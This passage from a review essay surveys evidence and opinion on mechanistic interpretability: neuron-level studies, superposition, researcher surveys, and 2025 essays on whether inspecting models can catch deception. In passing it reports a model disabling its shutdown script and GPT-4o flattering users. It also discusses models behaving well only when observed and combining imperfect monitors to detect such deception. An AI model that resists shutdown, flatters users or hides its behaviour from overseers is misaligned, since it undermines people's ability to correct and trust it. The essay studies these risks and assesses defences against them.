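Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more rigorous than the essay. It lists three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless: individual neurons might have no identifiable role, they might respond to too many kinds of input for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. It then tests each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, and leaves the rest idle.

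The researchers first deleted the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each run. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. A model that read only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That isn't a very demanding comparison. A description as loose as "places in America" would pick out the passages that excite a "Colorado" neuron from random text, and it would miss what Tigges and colleagues found in one such neuron, a rare second mode for "tornado". (The two words share an ending,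 which may or may not be the reason.)

The simulation test is much better. The researchers deleted a neuron's activations, replaced them with values predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Because the predicted values replace the neuron's own inside the running model, a plausible but wrong description should fail. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The paper also includes baselines made from random directions, which address whether neurons are any more readable than arbitrary combinations of them, a question the essay's percentages leave open.

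These results cover one model, and mainly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A neuron's effects may be easier to name than what activates it. Whenever a neuron in a transformer is active, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron that served two unrelated concepts through superposition should therefore add something of both each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept their meaning.

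One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active, from a system that Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce published in 2024, doesn't mention John, so someone who read only that description could easily have concluded that the neuron responds to unrelated things, like the cat-and-car neuron. However, Shone and Dunlap read outputs with the tool behind the J-space, which in its basic form covers only concepts that match a single word in the model's vocabulary. A neuron might therefore seem to add a single concept because the tool misses the others.

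### Superposition somewhere else

The same model could have clean neurons in some parts and superposition in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near their full capacity to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so compression is needed more there. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a method for splitting a network's weights into components found fewer active components than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

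If this is right, sparse autoencoders are still useful in the residual stream despite Cammarata's evidence about neurons. That evidence is also compatible with the interference that may explain some adversarial examples. The proposal rests partly on toy models, but it would explain why researchers who studied different parts of a transformer formed such different impressions of it.

### From labelled neurons to an understood model

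An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, also reports the sceptics' replies. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

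Potts made his remark before the companion paper came out, and "hunch" no longer seems a fair word for the claim about neurons. His second point still stands. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right. In the small network that does modular addition, a researcher could correctly label every neuron with the wave it responds to and still not realise that the network adds, because the explanation lies in how the waves combine. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

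Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly stand for related concepts, so the fact is readable in a sense, but no single neuron's label contains it.

The number of neurons involved also grows with the model. A pseudonymous team, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss from Goodfire's paper as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within it. These are the results for the dense models, which have no separate experts:

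| Family | Size (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

As a *share* of all neurons, the number fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. So the title overstates the case, because the larger models are sparser in Goodfire's sense and a count of neurons doesn't measure whether each has a clear meaning. The team promises a separate test of the 90%. But a full account of how the largest Gemma model predicts one token would still have to mention about 286,000 neurons, which would make it too long to follow even if every neuron were labeled correctly.

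The same team qualifies Goodfire's headline figure. Goodfire kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left intact a shared expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when the team measured them on the tokens their router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The team hasn't yet run this comparison on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on which token it is handling.

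Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons than explaining everything a model does with a token. As inneratom-ai acknowledge, Transluce had shown in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. The identifiability problem remains, since another set of neurons might explain the same behaviour equally well.

Individual neurons already have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without further training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes. They did better at steering, roughly matching trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra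 training. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it.

An auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour has a harder task, and the unexplained remainder matters more for that task than the explained 90%. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4% of them is 40,000 to 80,000. Labels on the others describe what those neurons do on the text that somebody examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that the field set out to explain and predict what models do in situations unlike their training. A neuron that represents "John" in every passage anyone has checked may have acquired a related second meaning that appears only in those situations.

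## Are machine-learning researchers more pessimistic than alignment researchers, and why?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have the strongest reason to want explanations that hold in untested situations. They also have a reputation for being more hopeful about interpretability than other machine-learning researchers, though the surveys support only a weak version of this claim. Mądry's "no hope" came from academic machine learning, while some of the boldest promises have come from Anthropic, whose founders set out to make AI safe. But many alignment researchers are also machine-learning researchers.

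### What the surveys asked

The most pessimistic figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Only 20% of the 912 people who answered one question thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance of 10 to 40%.

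By "true reasons", Grace and colleagues meant that the AI correctly explains its own decision-making in a way people can understand, so the answers don't directly measure confidence in interpretability. A respondent could think such explanations very unlikely and still expect researchers to work out the reasons by examining the model. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it adds numbers in one way and describes another. Respondents were more hopeful about 2043, with a median estimate of roughly even odds that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. But "at least some" systems is an easier target than "typical" ones, so the extra fifteen years may not account for all of the difference.

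O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as forecasters and so revealed little about how much they disagree. Their own survey, from the summer of 2024, has 4,260 respondents. Asked what one thing about AI worried them most, 3.8% named its "black box" character and 10.6% named malicious use. On a question about trading accuracy against explanation, AI researchers cared less about explanation on average than the British public did. That may reflect indifference rather than pessimism, since someone who doesn't much mind whether a system can be explained needn't have a view on whether attempts to explain it will succeed. Both surveys had low response rates, 15% in 2023 and 7.6% in 2024.

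Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of the field that deals with language, have answered more direct questions. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active authors, about 5% of those eligible, and asked whether most research of the previous five years on interpreting black-box models was on the wrong track. A majority of respondents thought that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, so agreement would not single out interpretability. It would not be an outsiders' view either, since 31% of respondents worked on interpretability or analysis themselves. The survey also predates most of the work on sparse autoencoders in language models.

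Two years later, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) surveyed 138 NLP researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five respondents considered interpretability research important. Among those who did not work on it, 60% got research ideas from it, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought that NLP progress since 2019 would have been slower without it, but not impossible. They considered it least useful for building large language models, where 31% called it unimportant.

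These results are probably too favorable to interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues recruited people through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people who find interpretability pointless have little reason to fill in a survey about it. Mosbach and colleagues also defined interpretability very broadly, to include any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave, so a favorable answer could come from someone who values studies of a model's robustness but sees little value in research on circuits.

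Most surprisingly, Mosbach and colleagues found that people who did interpretability research, read a lot of it or often used its concepts gave it less credit for progress in NLP than others did. They suggest that insiders judge the average paper, while outsiders know mainly the famous ones. If pessimism came mostly from outside the field, one would expect the opposite result.

The best evidence on alignment researchers is a 2024 survey of about 125 people, recruited almost entirely through a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that respondents were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and least excited about theory. But respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the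 problem before AI reached human-level general abilities, so ranking interpretability highly does not imply expecting it to succeed. Berg and colleagues suspect it ranks so high because it offers quick, measurable and prestigious results, though they have an interest in this explanation because they favour neglected approaches themselves.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists in AI reliability and security, about half of them academics, to rate research areas from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractable if $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They ranked 76 areas by the product of the two scores. The areas closest to mechanistic interpretability did very unevenly:

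| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5 |
| Developmental interpretability (how structure forms in training) | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 7–8 |
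| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 7–8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little, but the pattern of agreement is informative. Validating the methods was among the five areas raters agreed on most. Feature and circuit analysis had the second-highest disagreement, and its seven importance ratings were so widely spread that they must include both 1s and 5s. O'Brien and colleagues told people to rate only areas they knew, so this looks like a dispute among specialists.

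None of these surveys asked both groups the same question. One asked whether AI systems will explain themselves by 2028, another whether past research helped NLP, and a third which kinds of alignment research look promising. Their answers therefore can't be compared directly to determine which group is more pessimistic. The results suggest that alignment researchers rated interpretability highly among kinds of alignment research, and that NLP researchers found it useful for understanding models but much less useful for building them.

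### Three essays from 2025

The published arguments show more clearly what people disagree on. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability research needed to move faster. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years it will be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, as a brain scan does in people. But he worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

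Amodei argues for looking inside models because they may deceive people. Asking a model whether it deceives people is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be useful, but nobody should rely on it. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples developers hold back from training to check whether a model has learned something general. Training may teach a model to *appear* well-behaved. Inspecting its internals provides an independent check, as long as developers don't also train the model to pass it. They should even avoid consulting the check too often during one training run, since each change they make in response makes it a little less independent.

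This is a good reason to value interpretability even where behavioural tests are more accurate. But an independent check doesn't help if it is unreliable. Amodei concedes that a gap would remain between theory and practical value even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model. *AuditBench* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's goal is still some way off, since tools for inspecting a model's internals helped an AI auditor with some models and hindered it with others.

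A month after Amodei's essay came a reply of sorts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the goal asks for an impossible amount of compression:

1. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes.
2. A person can work only with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
3. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, a far smaller and cheaper model could probably have done the same job.
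4. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those cases.

Reducing a model from a terabyte to a kilobyte shrinks it by a factor of a billion. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule.

The third step holds for the small network that does modular addition, because its explanation is short and a one-line program could replace the network. But a short explanation of one behaviour of a large model doesn't make the model redundant. "It disabled the shutdown script because it had conflicting instructions" is a useful explanation of what Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but nobody could rebuild Gemini from it. Explanations can also be short because the listener already knows a lot. A person who has seen dogs can use the explanation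 "this neuron detects dogs" to make many predictions, even though it doesn't include a method for detecting dogs.

The fourth step is harder to answer. A person who hears "detects dogs" assumes the human concept and its boundaries, but the network's boundaries may differ. The compression argument is therefore a strong objection to certifying a whole model from short descriptions, but a fairly weak objection to using them to investigate a single incident.

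Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, researchers found a group of parts that seemed to perform a task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale the research down and start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. But steering along an honesty direction, one such technique, did worst of all the tools in *AuditBench*.

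In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts answers the objections he most often hears. One is that networks are too complex to understand. He replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things. He adds that biologists haven't given up, so AI researchers shouldn't either. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls understanding impossible in principle, but it doesn't quite answer the compression argument, because biologists rarely need to certify that an organism contains no mechanism of a certain kind.

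Another objection is that interpretability hasn't improved any models. Potts gives several counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the best existing one. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. This led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts also counts the informal analysis engineers used to improve the attention mechanism. But this definition of interpretability is so wide that it covers the work of nearly every careful engineer, and sceptics could accept his examples without changing their minds about circuits or sparse autoencoders.

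On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of its training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not use analysis of circuits or activations. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would invest first in adversarial testing and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He said he still had no interpretability success story to cite. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year comes closer to one.

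Potts and Hendrycks don't fit the stereotype that machine-learning researchers are more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability than alignment researchers. Potts is an NLP academic who loves the field and advises its researchers to "diversify away from AI safety". Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety when he advised people to assume that mechanistic interpretability would not work out.

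### Why opinions might still differ

Part of the tension is historical. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that came to study the same models with little contact between them. NLP researchers had been analysing the internals of language networks since about 2016, and had a popular workshop by 2018. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were losing credibility. When his group turned to language models in 2021, its work attracted people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, who feared that such models threatened human survival.

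Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication in case it helped developers build dangerous systems faster. Many NLP researchers did not know about the newcomers, and when they found out, they complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. For example, Nanda's popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

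Researchers who don't study circuits also drew complaints. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the NLP workshop, objected that a representation engineering paper co-written by Hendrycks ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

Amodei describes "cultural resistance" in academia and cites reports that a major machine-learning conference used a pretext to reject a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability. One rejected workshop is weak evidence. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at the two main NLP conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers adopting the word "mechanistic" because students and funders like it. Academics may well resent newcomers who don't cite them without thinking the work is hopeless.

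The older community also remembers more failures. NLP researchers hoped that attention maps, which show which words a model draws on, would explain its answers, but by 2019 they were arguing over whether the maps explained anything. Probes raised similar doubts when they did suspiciously well on random networks. Hase told AXRP that people loved saliency maps for image networks because the pictures looked convincing, such as one suggesting that a network had recognised a husky by the snow behind it. But the maps mostly failed to help people in studies, and theorists showed that some methods could do no better than chance in certain settings.

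Many popular guides to mechanistic interpretability begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss all this. Someone who has seen two or three attractive methods fail will want the next one compared with a baseline before believing in it. That is a stricter standard, but it doesn't imply that they expect the method to do worse than the baseline. These standards are also spreading. DeepMind's interpretability team now tries the simplest methods first, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends.

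Researchers' different aims probably matter more than either history or memory. A researcher who wants a better translation system can measure whether the translations improved. If a prompt improves them more than a sparse autoencoder does, the researcher has little reason to use the autoencoder. A researcher who fears that a model behaves well only when observed can't rule that out by observing its behavior, so even a weak signal from inside the model may be valuable. The two could agree about every experiment in the literature and still disagree about whether interpretability deserves another ten years of work.

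The surveys are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. NLP researchers saw the least use for interpretability in building language models. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 4.0% of AI researchers named alignment and control as their main worry, and 3.4% named existential risk. If those are the problems that make studying models' internals seem urgent, most of the field is mainly worried about other things.

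Self-selection is another reason, since people who think safety requires understanding a model's internals join the field, while those who think such understanding is impossible work on something else. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, has been a main route into the field since 2021, and that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants. Hendrycks and Hiscott think temperament matters too, because mechanistic interpretability attracts "neats", researchers who like clean mathematical accounts, and repels "scruffies", who are content if a messy system works.

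Selection of this kind would make interpretability researchers hopeful whether or not the hope was justified, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the methods will succeed. The same caution applies to critics who have built their careers on other approaches. But Mosbach and colleagues found that insiders were more critical, which we wouldn't expect if selection were the only cause. Perhaps people arrive hopeful and become more cautious when their own experiments fail. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether that happens.

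### Sceptics who worry about alignment

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who take the dangers of AI very seriously. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce those dangers and rejected most of them. He thought that detecting deception by inspecting a model was out of reach, and that the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones was doomed. He also pointed out that interpretability could do harm by giving companies a false sense of control or helping them build more capable systems. Researchers had already made language models run faster with a technique similar to one used in interpretability.

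Segerie's main objection was about priorities. Even perfect interpretability would not stop someone from misusing a model or a company from releasing it recklessly, so he wanted more work on coordination between developers and governments. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. In the discussion, one person replied that it was almost the only area in which juniors could be productive. A training course organiser said many participants had drifted into interpretability because they spent so much time around people who did it. Both replies suggest that the field's popularity among alignment researchers is a poor measure of how far they believe in it. Segerie later became somewhat more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, but he kept his view of the priorities.

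Nanda's doubts carry particular weight because he leads an interpretability team and once believed interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that it will not reliably detect deception in superintelligent systems, at least without a major breakthrough. The tools miss things, and nobody can measure how much without a ground truth. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside the cleaner structure that researchers like to study. Failing to find a mechanism for deception also doesn't show that none exists.

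Nanda accepts that a clever model could fake its behaviour, but he objects that people hold only behavioural tests to this standard and forget that interpretability has equally serious problems. He would combine many imperfect checks. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. Interpretability is therefore worth having even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes. He suggests using probes that need little compute as a first filter, then running slower, more compute-intensive checks on whatever they flag.

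This is close to Amodei's point about an independent check, and the two share much of the same concern about advanced AI, but they differ on how reliable the check can become. Amodei hopes for a scan that is very likely to catch a wide range of problems. Nanda doubts that any method, inside or outside the model, will give high reliability against a superintelligence. He tentatively defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. In the arithmetic above, even two fully independent monitors fall far short of that level.

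Reactions to Cammarata's essay also did not divide by field. The doubters included Potts from NLP and Hilton and Nanda from alignment.

Even a single researcher can be hard to assign to a camp. Hase, for example, told AXRP that he tends to sound optimistic to people from other subfields and a little pessimistic to his interpretability colleagues, so his answer to a survey about the field's progress might depend on who he thought would read it. He thinks the field has made real progress, for instance in knowing when researchers have a ground truth and when they are guessing. With colleagues, though, the conversation turns to false starts and why some result did not hold up. He also described the field as still building tools that might one day catch safety failures, and working out how to test them.
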